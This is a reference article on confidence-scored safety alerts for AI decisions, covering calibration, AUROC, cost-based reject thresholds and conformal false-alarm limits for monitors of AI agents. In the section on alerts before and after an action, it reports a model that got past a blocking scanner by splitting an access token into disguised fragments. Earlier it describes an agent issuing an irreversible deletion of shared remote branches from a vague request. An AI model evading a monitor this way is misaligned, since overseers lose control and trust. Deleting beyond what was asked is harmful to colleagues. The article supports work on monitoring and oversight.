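# Confidence-scored safety alerts for AI decisions

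## What a confidence-scored safety alert is

A confidence-scored safety alert is a warning or block that a program raises about an AI model's decision, based on a number attached to that decision. The decision can be any output that something else acts on, such as a diagnosis from a medical image, a loan approval, or a command that a software agent is about to run. The number, called a confidence score, should rise with the chance that the decision is correct or safe. The program that scores decisions, called a monitor, compares the score with one or more thresholds to determine whether the decision goes ahead, waits for a person, or is blocked.

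The main argument for such a gate is that it saves people time. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that an agent without one must either act on every answer, including the wrong ones, or send every answer to a reviewer and work no faster than the reviewers do.

### One decision from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the AI company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same program, and they can be local, on the user's own machine, or remote, on a server that colleagues often share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

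That command is the decision, and the monitor receives it along with the user's request before it runs. Anthropic's monitor answers only yes or no, so suppose a scoring monitor returns 0.35 as the chance that the user authorised this deletion. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives three illustrative bands: decisions above 95% proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may get extra checks or human review, and those below 70% get close oversight or a cautious fallback. The right cutoffs depend on the consequences of errors. At 0.35, the command falls in the lowest band and does not run. A sensible fallback would be to ask the user which branches they meant.

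Anthropic gives three reasons for blocking the command: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have had only local branches in mind. The first and third concern what the user wanted, and the second concerns how much harm a mistake would do. A single score doesn't separate these concerns, so it helps to have labels as well.

### Safe, unknown, high-stake, unsafe

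No standard seems to define labels for single AI decisions, and usage varies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes even the common terminology of monitoring as nascent. The four definitions below are therefore working definitions.

A decision is *safe* when the monitor is confident enough for the system to act on it without review. Meeting this threshold doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct or harmless. The Alan Turing Institute warns that high-confidence outputs can still be wrong or harmful, particularly when the input is unlike the training data or someone has crafted it to deceive.

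A decision is *unknown* when the model or the monitor has no sound basis for judging it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, separates two causes, ambiguity and novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a case as ambiguous when the right label is unclear for cases like it, and as novel when the training data held few or no cases like it. The request "Clean up old branches" is ambiguous because the wording leaves open whether remote branches count. A scan of a child is novel to an image-reading model trained only on scans of adults. The model can resolve the ambiguous request by asking the user a question, but questioning the patient would not make up for the missing training data.

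A decision is *high-stake* when an error would have serious consequences, however unlikely the error is. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an interaction as high-stakes if the context indicates that a language model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, and gives investment and medical advice as examples. Suppose the user had written "delete every remote branch merged before June". The monitor could then be almost certain that the command matches the request, so the decision would be confident, but it would also be high-stake because the deletion is irreversible.

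A decision is *unsafe* when the monitor rates it as probably harmful. A low confidence score alone does not make a decision unsafe, since a wrong answer to a quiz question may score very low and hurt nobody. If an agent sends a company's passwords to an outside server, a monitor can justifiably predict harm with high confidence.

The four labels describe different things, so a system that uses all of them needs more than one number, or at least a score plus some rules about which actions are high-stake. It also needs an order of precedence, because labels can overlap. One workable order is to block unsafe actions, then send high-stake ones to a person, then defer unknown ones to a person or a stronger system, and let the rest through as safe. Under that order, the original branch deletion, which is both unknown and high-stake, goes to a person.

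The closest existing standard is for cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, for example because software misreads the road, and it names machine learning as a case where this matters. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios on two axes, known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous, and aims to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. The standard classifies driving scenarios rather than single model decisions, so it can't be applied here directly, but it treats ignorance and danger separately, as the labels above do.

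### Where the score comes from

Monitors can draw on six main sources for a score.

- Class probability: a classifier spreads a total of 1 over the possible answers, and the largest share serves as the score.
- Token probabilities: a language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, each with a probability, and an average of the logarithms of those probabilities gives a score for the whole answer.
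- Agreement among repeated answers: the system puts the same question to the model many times and measures how far the answers coincide.
- Stated confidence: the model writes down how sure it is.
- A probe: a small classifier reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and turns them into a probability.
- A second model: another model, or a separate call to the same one, reads the decision and grades it.

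*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for language models based on token probabilities, agreement or stated confidence, with several variants of each. All of these methods produce estimates. Alves and Vermeersch note that no value a language model computes while generating text is the probability that its whole answer is correct.

The arithmetic behind a confidence score can be simple. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measures how consistently a model answers by asking most of its models each question 20 times. It takes the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they scatter, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from 1. Twenty identical answers score 1, even if they are all wrong, and answers spread evenly over every option score 0.

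The probe in Alves and Vermeersch takes the 2,304 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token of the answer, rescales each to a common range to get a list **z**, and computes

p = σ(**w** · **z** + b),

where **w** is a list of 2,304 learned weights, b is one more learned number, and σ is the function that squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists of adjusting **w** and b on answers already marked right or wrong. If the marks record safety instead of correctness, the same equation yields a risk score. McKenzie and colleagues train their probes on stakes. It is therefore worth asking of any score what it is a score *of*.

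### Measuring a score on 1,000 decisions

In this invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 900 safe and 100 unsafe, and two monitors score all of them.

| Score from monitor A | Score from monitor B | Decisions | Actually safe | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 750 | 735 | 15 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

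With the threshold at 0.95, monitor A raises an alert on every decision that scores below it, for a total of 250 alerts. The false alarm rate is the share of safe decisions that the monitor flags, here 165 of 900, or 18%. The miss rate is the share of unsafe decisions that it fails to flag, 15 of 100, or 15%. Alert precision is the share of alerts that are for unsafe decisions, 85 of 250, or 34%. Coverage is the share of all decisions that go ahead without review, 750 of 1,000, or 75%.

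With the same monitor and the threshold lowered to 0.50, only the bottom row raises alerts. Coverage rises to 90%, the false alarm rate drops to 3% and precision rises to 70%, but the miss rate also rises, to 30%.

Two other measures describe the score itself and don't depend on the threshold. Calibration is how closely scores match observed frequencies. Monitor A is perfectly calibrated, since 98% of the decisions it scores 0.98 are safe, and the other two rows also match. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the score separates safe decisions from unsafe ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen safe decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with a tie counting as half. Monitor A's AUROC is 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

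Monitor B gives every decision 0.90. Exactly 90% of the decisions are safe, so monitor B is perfectly calibrated too. But every pair is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold flags either all 1,000 decisions or none. Alves and Vermeersch write that such a score is "perfectly calibrated yet carries no information". They found nearly the same thing when they had a small language model state its own confidence. The typical gap between score and accuracy was only 0.07, but the AUROC was 0.57. Their probe had a gap of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking, because a simple rescaling can bring scores into line with frequencies, but no rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order can improve their ranking.

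AUROC can also fall below 0.5, which makes the confidence score misleading if nobody notices. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) examines models built to return a decision and a probability without writing any text. With ordinary answer labels, one model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When the labels contradicted their written definitions, AUROC fell to 0.24. The most confident decisions were then the most likely to be wrong, so a gate would have let errors through and sent correct answers to review.

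### Alerts in testing and alerts in live use

All of these measures except coverage need the two right-hand columns of the table. A team has these columns in testing. Alves and Vermeersch, for example, used questions with reference answers, so a program could mark every response. The columns are usually blank in live use. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable true answers among the barriers to monitoring deployed systems, and cite earlier work that found these labels often come late, cost a lot or never come.

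Human review fills part of the gap. People review alerts, so a team can estimate alert precision from what they find, but misses are among the decisions that nobody reviews. With monitor A's threshold at 0.50, the 900 unflagged decisions contain 30 unsafe ones, and a team can learn this only by checking some of those 900. A random sample of 90 would include about three unsafe ones. For much the same reason, Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people review a fraction of high-confidence answers.

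Test results can also make a monitor look better than it will be in real use, because unsafe decisions are often far more common in tests. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, balanced their evaluation sets so that half the cases were high-stakes. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but precision depends heavily on the share of decisions that are unsafe. If monitor A's false alarm and miss rates at the 0.50 threshold stay the same, its precision is about 95% when half of decisions are unsafe. When one in 1,000 is unsafe, precision is about 2%, and reviewers will see about 48 false alarms for every real problem.

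Measurements from live systems are scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

### Alerts before and after the action

An alert's usefulness depends on when the monitor scores the action. If it scores the branch deletion before the command runs, someone can review the command while the branches still exist. An alert raised after the deletion can only prompt a repair. However, checking every action before it runs makes the agent wait.

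Anthropic's monitor checks commands before they run, while OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that works alongside the agent. It reviews a model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the verdict. In some configurations it can stop the conversation, but an action may already have finished by then, and stopping does not undo it. Developers can also subscribe to a notice named "safety.alert.created", which contains an identifier that their software uses to fetch a category of concern and sometimes a brief reason. According to OpenAI, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, and it does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

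One advantage of later alerts is that the monitor has more information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a scanner had blocked for using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole string. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. It can pause a session partway through and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

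## Setting the thresholds from the costs of errors

Decision theory can replace round-number cutoffs such as 70% and 95% with cutoffs calculated from the costs of errors. Given the probability that a decision is safe and three costs, a few lines of algebra give two thresholds. The system should act when the score is above the upper threshold, block when it is below the lower one, and send the decision to a person when it falls in between.

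### Two thresholds from three costs

Let p be the probability that a decision is safe. Acting on an unsafe decision loses L, blocking a safe one loses b, and a review costs r. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right, so a review costs r and nothing more. The expected losses are then:

- act: (1 − p)L
- block: pb
- review: r

The system should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Acting has a lower expected cost than review when (1 − p)L < r, which rearranges to p > 1 − r/L. Blocking has a lower expected cost than review when pb < r, or p < r/b. Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between those two values.

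With r = 5, b = 50 and L = 500, in any unit the team chooses, the system acts above 0.99, blocks below 0.10 and asks for a review in between. The branch deletion from the earlier example scored 0.35. The expected loss is 0.65 × 500 = 325 for running it, 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 for blocking it and 5 for asking the user, so the system should ask.

L affects only the upper threshold and b only the lower one. The table keeps r at 5 and b at 50.

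| Loss from acting on an unsafe decision (L) | Block below | Act above | Review is never worthwhile once r reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 25 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.99 | about 45 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 0.9999 | just under 50 |

In the bottom row, the system may act only when the chance of harm is below one in 10,000, and confirming that any score is that reliable would take tens of thousands of labelled cases. In practice, a decision with a very large L therefore goes to a person whatever the monitor's confidence score, which is why there is a high-stake label.

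The last column shows when the middle band vanishes. As r increases, the lower threshold rises and the upper one falls until they meet at r = bL/(b + L). Above that value, a review costs more than it can save at any score, so a single threshold remains, and the rule is to act if p is above L/(L + b) and block otherwise. For L = 500, that threshold is about 0.91.

Costs also determine whether a monitor is worth running. In the invented example of 1,000 decisions, monitor A gave 750 of them a score of 0.98. If L is 50, the system can act on those 750 decisions, 15 of which are unsafe, for a loss of 15 × 50 = 750. Reviewing the other 250 costs 1,250, so the total is 2,000, compared with 5,000 for reviewing everything. If L is 500, none of monitor A's scores is above the 0.99 threshold, so every decision goes to review and the monitor saves nothing. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is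 0.88 in both cases.

### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other documents. Such a machine may reject a smudged digit it cannot read, which then goes to a rescan or a human inspector. Chow published the rule in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and developed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

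Chow's general version allows a different cost for every kind of mistake, since misreading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than misreading it as a nine. The version that became standard has only three costs, one each for errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow defines t as the extra cost of a rejection over a correct reading, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct reading. The machine accepts the most probable character if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects. The derivation above reduces to this rule when L and b are equal, with t = r/L. With only two possible answers, the machine never rejects if t is above one half, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half.

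Chow's 1970 paper shows that t is the number of errors prevented by each further rejection. At a threshold of 0.99, t is 0.01, so about 100 further reviews prevent one further error. At 5 per review, those reviews cost 500, which equals the loss they prevent. As the machine rejects more cases, it takes more reviews to prevent each further error, which is why the last few errors are so expensive to remove.

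The other result is that a team can calculate the error rate without marking any answers. The simplest way is to add up 1 − p over all the decisions the system acted on. For monitor A's 750 decisions at 0.98, the sum is 750 × 0.02 = 15, which matches the number of unsafe ones. This would help with live systems, where true answers are scarce, but it works only if p is a true probability. *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions* (Fukunaga and Kessell, 1972) examined what happens when the classifier has to estimate its probabilities from data, and found that the error rate calculated from rejections was then lower than the actual one. A team that uses this method is therefore likely to underestimate its system's error rate.

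### Three-way decisions, and reviewers who make mistakes

Yiyu Yao arrived at the same structure from rough set theory, the mathematics of categories whose boundaries can't be fully determined from the available information. The original papers are *Three-way decisions with probabilistic rough sets* (2010) and *The superiority of three-way decisions in probabilistic rough set models* (2011), both listed in the University of Regina's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*. The system accepts a case above a threshold α, rejects it below a threshold β, and defers in between. Liu, Yao and Li (2011) call the middle option a deferred or non-committed decision. Both thresholds follow from a table of six losses, one for each of the three actions when the case belongs to the category and one for each when it does not.

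Because that table has separate entries for deferring a safe case and deferring an unsafe one, it can accommodate a fallible reviewer. Say the reviewer approves a fraction m of unsafe decisions and blocks a fraction f of safe ones. A review then has an expected loss of r + (1 − p)mL + pfb, and the thresholds become:

- act if p > (L(1 − m) − r) / (L(1 − m) + fb)
- block if p < (r + mL) / (b(1 − f) + mL)

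Setting m and f to zero gives the earlier rule. Suppose r = 5, b = 50 and L = 500, as before, but the reviewer approves 10% of unsafe decisions and rejects 10% of safe ones. The upper threshold then falls from 0.99 to 0.98, and the lower one rises from 0.10 to 0.58. A decision with a 40% chance of being safe, which went to review under the earlier rule, is now blocked. Blocking it has an expected loss of 20, while reviewing it has an expected loss of 37, mostly from unsafe decisions that the reviewer would approve.

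The effect is stronger when stakes are high. At L = 50,000 and the same error rates, the system should block everything below about 0.992 and use the reviewer only between 0.992 and 0.9998. The working order of labels in this reference sends every high-stake decision to a person, which therefore assumes that the person rarely approves something harmful. If that assumption is wrong, blocking by default has a lower expected cost, at least when blocking costs as little as 50.

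A team also can't safely take m and f from the reviewer's average performance. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models mammography programs in which software settles the clearest cases and radiologists read the rest. Curves that assumed no correlation between the software's scores and the radiologists' did not match the performance based on the radiologists' actual readings. Cases that are hard for the software may well be hard for people too, so m and f should be the reviewer's error rates on cases in the middle band.

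### Thresholds from required predictive values

Many hospitals would rather specify how reliable an automatic decision must be than put a number on the harm of a missed cancer. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds the middle band from such reliability requirements. In its framework, SA-ROC (safety-aware receiver operating characteristic), clinicians set a minimum positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, and a minimum negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct.

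A program then tries every score in a set of labelled cases as a cutoff. The model's scores here measure risk, so a high score means disease is probable. The program finds the lowest cutoff where the cases at or above it meet the positive target, and the highest cutoff where the cases below it meet the negative target. Cases at or above the first cutoff form the rule-in zone, and the software may escalate them by itself. Cases below the second form the rule-out zone, and the software may set them aside. The remaining cases form the gray zone and go to a person.

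The framework can reveal differences between products that AUROC does not show. Kim and colleagues compared two mammography products, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, on 1,000 past cases, 40% of them positive. The first product had the better AUROC, 0.928 against 0.882, and left fewer cases in the gray zone when the targets were below 95%. But when the negative target was 100%, meaning that no cancer could fall in the rule-out zone, the second product did better, ruling out 290 cases against 167 for the first.

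That reversal is fragile because a 100% target sets the cutoff at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so a single unusual case can move it a long way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strict targets depend on the tails of the score distribution, where there are few cases. Finding no cancers among 290 cases is also compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

A less obvious drawback of predictive values is that they are averages over a whole zone. In the example with monitor A, a rule that 96% of released decisions must be safe would release both the 750 decisions scored 0.98 and the 150 scored 0.90, because 870 of those 900 are safe. But 15 of the 150 are unsafe, so at L = 500 releasing them loses 7,500, while reviewing them would cost 750. The very safe decisions offset the doubtful ones in the average, whereas the cost rule applies to each score separately.

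Like alert precision, predictive values depend on how common the problem is. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy has a negative predictive value of 99%, so it would meet a 99% target while ruling out disease in every patient. Kim and colleagues simulated prevalences from 1% to 40% and found that the two products responded very differently, which is a good reason to recompute the cutoffs at each site.

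*Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) concludes that predictive values may not be practical for judging whether a rule-out device benefits a screening program as a whole. Adding any such device that does better than guessing is guaranteed to raise the program's positive predictive value, so a rise reveals little about whether the device is worth having. The paper proposes expected utility instead, which weighs the program's benefits against its harms.

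SA-ROC can also work from costs. Clinicians can enter a value for each outcome instead of the two targets, and the program finds the cutoffs with the highest total value. When Kim and colleagues treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best policy ruled out nobody and sent everyone except the most certain positives to a person. The cost rule behaves the same way as L grows without limit. Radiologists also struggled with the cases in the gray zone, so a perfect reviewer is a poor assumption for them.

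A single accuracy target gives a simpler band. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) have a model abstain whenever neither of two answers reaches a required probability, such as 90%. If the probabilities are calibrated, accuracy on the cases the model answers is at least 90%. In their example, a model estimates a 62% chance of melanoma and abstains. An expert then checks two visual features of the lesion, the estimate rises to 95%, and the model answers. Checking two features presumably takes less time than making a full diagnosis, which would lower r and widen the range of scores over which review is worthwhile.

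### Training the model to say "to be decided"

The methods so far apply thresholds to a score after the model produces it. Another approach is to train the model on examples where the right answer is to wait. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) does this with EvaluatorDPT, a text classifier that answers YES (act), NO (block) or TBD (to be decided).

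There is a reasonable case for this, because a probability of 0.5 that a decision is safe can mean either that the evidence points both ways or that there is hardly any. A single score for "safe" can't distinguish the two, but a model that has seen examples of missing evidence might learn to recognise it. In one of Chandrasekaran's examples, the claim is that a manager approved all new projects, and the statement given is that the manager approved one. The statement doesn't contradict the claim, but it is far too little evidence to act on.

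On 44,597 test cases, EvaluatorDPT had an accuracy of 0.826. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of that label's true cases found, was 0.831 for YES, 0.849 for NO and 0.796 for TBD, so deferral was the hardest of the three. Of the 14,064 cases whose correct label was TBD, the model classified 1,729 as YES and 1,143 as NO, which means it failed to defer in about one in five of them. Its average confidence in the mistaken YES classifications was 0.74.

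Those figures show that a model can learn the TBD label, but not that learning it works better than thresholding. In Chandrasekaran's comparison with forced YES/NO answers, the F1 for TBD is necessarily zero, because a model that can't answer TBD gets every TBD case wrong. Rejecting the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence, based on EvaluatorDPT's own scores, raised the average F1 over the three labels from 0.825 to about 0.863, but the higher figure covers only the remaining cases. A comparison with a separately trained two-answer model that uses a reject threshold would settle the question, and Chandrasekaran lists this as future work.

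The labels are a further limitation. They come mainly from public collections of sentence pairs, in which annotators marked whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Pairs marked as open were labelled TBD. These labels describe how the sentences relate and don't measure whether a review would be worthwhile. A reviewer's time may be better spent on a dangerous action backed by good evidence than on a harmless one backed by thin evidence. Chandrasekaran did not test the model in areas such as loan approval or content moderation, and says that each would need its own validation.

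The test also doesn't attach costs to errors. The model answered YES to 1,014 cases that should have been NO, and NO to 994 that should have been YES. These two groups of errors lower accuracy by nearly the same amount. At the example's costs of 500 per wrongful approval and 50 per wrongful block, the approvals would lose 507,000 and the blocks 49,700.

EvaluatorDPT also needs thresholds. Operators can require a minimum probability for each answer, and the system falls back to TBD when no answer reaches its minimum. Chandrasekaran recommends this so that an organisation can become more or less cautious without retraining the model. Someone still has to choose the minimums, and the obvious basis is how serious the errors would be.

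### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to the cost method is that its inputs are seldom available. Chow took the costs as given, and Chandrasekaran leaves whoever deploys the model to set them. Few teams could estimate the cost of a wrongly deleted branch to within a factor of ten, and their confidence scores are rarely true probabilities.

The standard reply is that any team that picks a threshold is already assigning relative costs to the errors, even if it never states them. If a system acts only above a score u, then u = 1 − r/L, where L is the cost of an unsafe action and r is the cost of a review, so L/r = 1/(1 − u). A threshold of 0.90 therefore implies that one unsafe action is as bad as 10 reviews, 0.95 implies 20, and 0.99 implies 100. Blocking everything below 0.70 would imply that blocking a safe decision costs only about 1.4 times as much as reviewing it, which would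 be odd for most businesses.

A team's threshold implies a ratio between the costs of errors and reviews even if the team never thinks about costs. Chow's 1957 paper gives an alternative for such cases, which is to fix the share of cases that the machine may reject and then minimise errors. The best rule is again a probability threshold. If reviewers can handle 250 of monitor A's 1,000 decisions, the cutoff has to lie between 0.90 and 0.98. With that review capacity, the team is behaving as though an unsafe action is between 10 and 50 times as bad as a review.

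The reply seems right about costs. It turns a vague question into one that people can answer, though it doesn't supply the missing number. Most engineers can't say what a deleted branch is worth in money, but they can probably say whether they would answer 20 quick questions to avoid losing one. A team can also calculate how much a bad guess would add to its costs. If L is really 500 and the team believes it is 50, using monitor A costs 8,750 per 1,000 decisions instead of 5,000. If L is really 50 and the team believes it is 500, the cost is 5,000 instead of 2,000. In these cases, a tenfold error in L raises the cost by a factor of about two or three, so a rough estimate is well worth having.

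The formula L/r = 1/(1 − u) gives the number of reviews that a cutoff u treats as equal to one unsafe action, but only if the score is calibrated. If decisions scored 0.95 are safe only 80% of the time, a team that sets the cutoff at 0.95 is treating an unsafe action as equal to 5 reviews while believing it has chosen 20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent could similarly have separate thresholds for deleting files, sending messages and spending money, which would also allow a different L for each kind of action.

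Some later methods depend less on the raw probability. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) starts from Chow's cost model and presents two algorithms that learn an uncertainty score, with a proof that they approach the proper score as data accumulate. For uncalibrated models, Joren and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of treating the output as a score and tuning the cutoff on a calibration set. To apply this to costs, a team would count how many labelled decisions just above a proposed cutoff were unsafe. If r/L is 0.01 and 3 in 100 of those decisions were unsafe, the cutoff is too low, regardless of the number the monitor gave them.

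## What statistical theory can guarantee about alerts

Cost-based thresholds need scores that are true probabilities, and few monitors produce them. A limit on false alarms is easier to guarantee because it requires only a score of some kind and a set of cases that people have confirmed as safe. The monitor doesn't have to be well calibrated or even good. However, this guarantee alone doesn't limit how many unsafe decisions the monitor misses, because it covers only how often safe decisions trigger alerts.

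### A threshold from 999 safe cases

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold by a method known as conformal risk control. Their monitor gives high scores to safe output and raises an alert when a score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, a team collects n safe cases that played no part in training the monitor and counts how many of them each candidate threshold would flag. A threshold that flags k of them is acceptable if

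(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on the false alarm rate. The team uses the highest acceptable threshold, because that one catches the most unsafe cases.

With 999 safe cases and a limit of 5%, k + 1 is at most 50, so the threshold may flag at most 49 of them. The team sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 50th as λ.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next decision. If that decision is safe and comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alert only if it lands in the lowest 50, which has a 5% chance of happening. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works whether they come from a probe, a stated confidence or anything else.

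Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use the same ranking to sort emails into several levels of response. Their scores measure suspicion, so a high score is bad. Each new email gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If p is above 0.10, the email goes through. Between 0.01 and 0.10 it goes to an analyst, and between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist. At 0.005 or below, the system blocks it, but staff can reverse the block. The calibration set held 2,000 legitimate emails, so the system blocks a new email only if at most nine of them look at least as suspicious. On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails are sent for review or blocked, at most 1% go to a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked.

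A p-value of 0.005 means that very few legitimate emails look this suspicious. It is easy to mistake for the chance that the email is legitimate, but if attacks are rare enough, most emails that look this suspicious could still be legitimate.

Coarse scores can make the rule stricter than the false-alarm limit requires, which lowers detection. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older language model, for the probability that an email was phishing, it returned only 10 distinct values. One cutoff flagged 0.1% of legitimate test emails and the next flagged 1.5%. A 1% limit therefore required the stricter cutoff, and detection fell from 89% to 56%. Averaging three randomised answers per email gave 105 distinct values and 73% detection within the same limit.

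For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned the ordinary way on validation emails flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails against a target of 1%, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8%. This comparison needs some care, since the ordinary method probably missed its target because of how it handled tied scores. The validation set contained about 1,700 legitimate emails, so chance can hardly explain a fourfold miss.

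### On average, or with 95% confidence

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) formally states the rule as an average over both the new case and the calibration data, so 5% is the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. The team has only one set, and its threshold may give a higher or lower rate. If the 999 cases are independent, about 95% of possible calibration sets lead to an actual false alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and almost half lead to a rate above 5%.

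The false alarm rate varies more when the calibration set is small. With a target of 1% and 100 legitimate emails, Bista and colleagues measured an average false alarm rate of 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across random sets. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

A team that wants more assurance can use a high-probability guarantee. At a 95% confidence level, for example, it sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of possible calibration sets would lead to a false alarm rate above the limit. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) does this by calculating an upper bound on the true false alarm rate for each possible k, the number of safe calibration cases that trigger an alert, then taking the largest k whose bound is within the limit. For 999 safe cases and a 5% limit, k is 38, compared with 49 under the average guarantee.

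The lower threshold also catches fewer unsafe cases. Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions with a slightly different bound. They suggest using the high-probability version when a single safety violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration cases.

### Why a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases

The most cautious threshold a team can take from its calibration set is one that flags none of the safe cases. Gao gives the smallest number of independent safe cases, m, that can support even this threshold:

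m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the limit on the false alarm rate, and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds it. If the true rate were α, the chance that none of m independent safe cases triggered an alert would be (1 − α)^m. The formula gives the number of cases needed to bring that chance down to δ. With both α and δ at 5%, it gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 cases.

| Limit | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
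|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

A team with fewer cases than this cannot justify any threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few for even a 10% limit.

The same arithmetic applies to the share of released decisions that are unsafe, where the bottom row matters most. In the earlier cost example, an action that would lose 50,000 if unsafe could run without review only when the chance of harm was below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that decisions above a cutoff fixed in advance meet this standard, a team has to check about 30,000 of them and find none unsafe. If it finds one unsafe decision, it has to check about 47,000 in total.

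An agent that deletes branches 20 times a day would take about four years to make 30,000 deletions. Simulating deletions would be faster, but simulated deletions are useful evidence only if they resemble real ones, and the team would have to start counting again after a change to the model or the monitor. So for rare actions that could do serious harm, a team will seldom have enough evidence to skip review, no matter how high the confidence score is.

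### False alarms over a whole task

Agents work in steps, and a monitor that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a safe task has a false alarm rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a monitor with a false-alert rate of only 5% per step would interrupt 22.6% of safe tasks with five steps, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with 20. These figures assume that false alerts are independent across steps.

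Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because a task that looks odd at one step tends to look odd at the next. Without assuming independence, if 5% of tasks trigger an alert at each step, the share that trigger at least one alert over ten steps can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks trigger alerts at every step, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one.

A team could set the limit at 0.5% per step, which keeps the chance of a false alarm in a ten-step task within 5% under any pattern of dependence between steps. But confirming that limit with 95% confidence takes 598 independent cases instead of 59, and the limit is stricter than necessary when false alarms cluster. Longer tasks can also exceed 5%. At 0.5% per step, a task with 100 independent steps has a 39% chance of a false alarm.

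Schirmer and colleagues avoid much of this by treating the whole sequence as one case. An alert at any step flags the sequence, so only the lowest score in the sequence matters. The 999 calibration cases are 999 complete safe tasks, and the rule for choosing λ stays the same. Dependence between steps no longer matters, because the lowest score already reflects it.

Someone still has to decide what counts as one task. If an agent may attempt a job ten times, its user has to deal with the alerts from all ten attempts. In one test, Gao therefore groups repeated attempts at the same job into a single case.

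### Limits on misses and on harm

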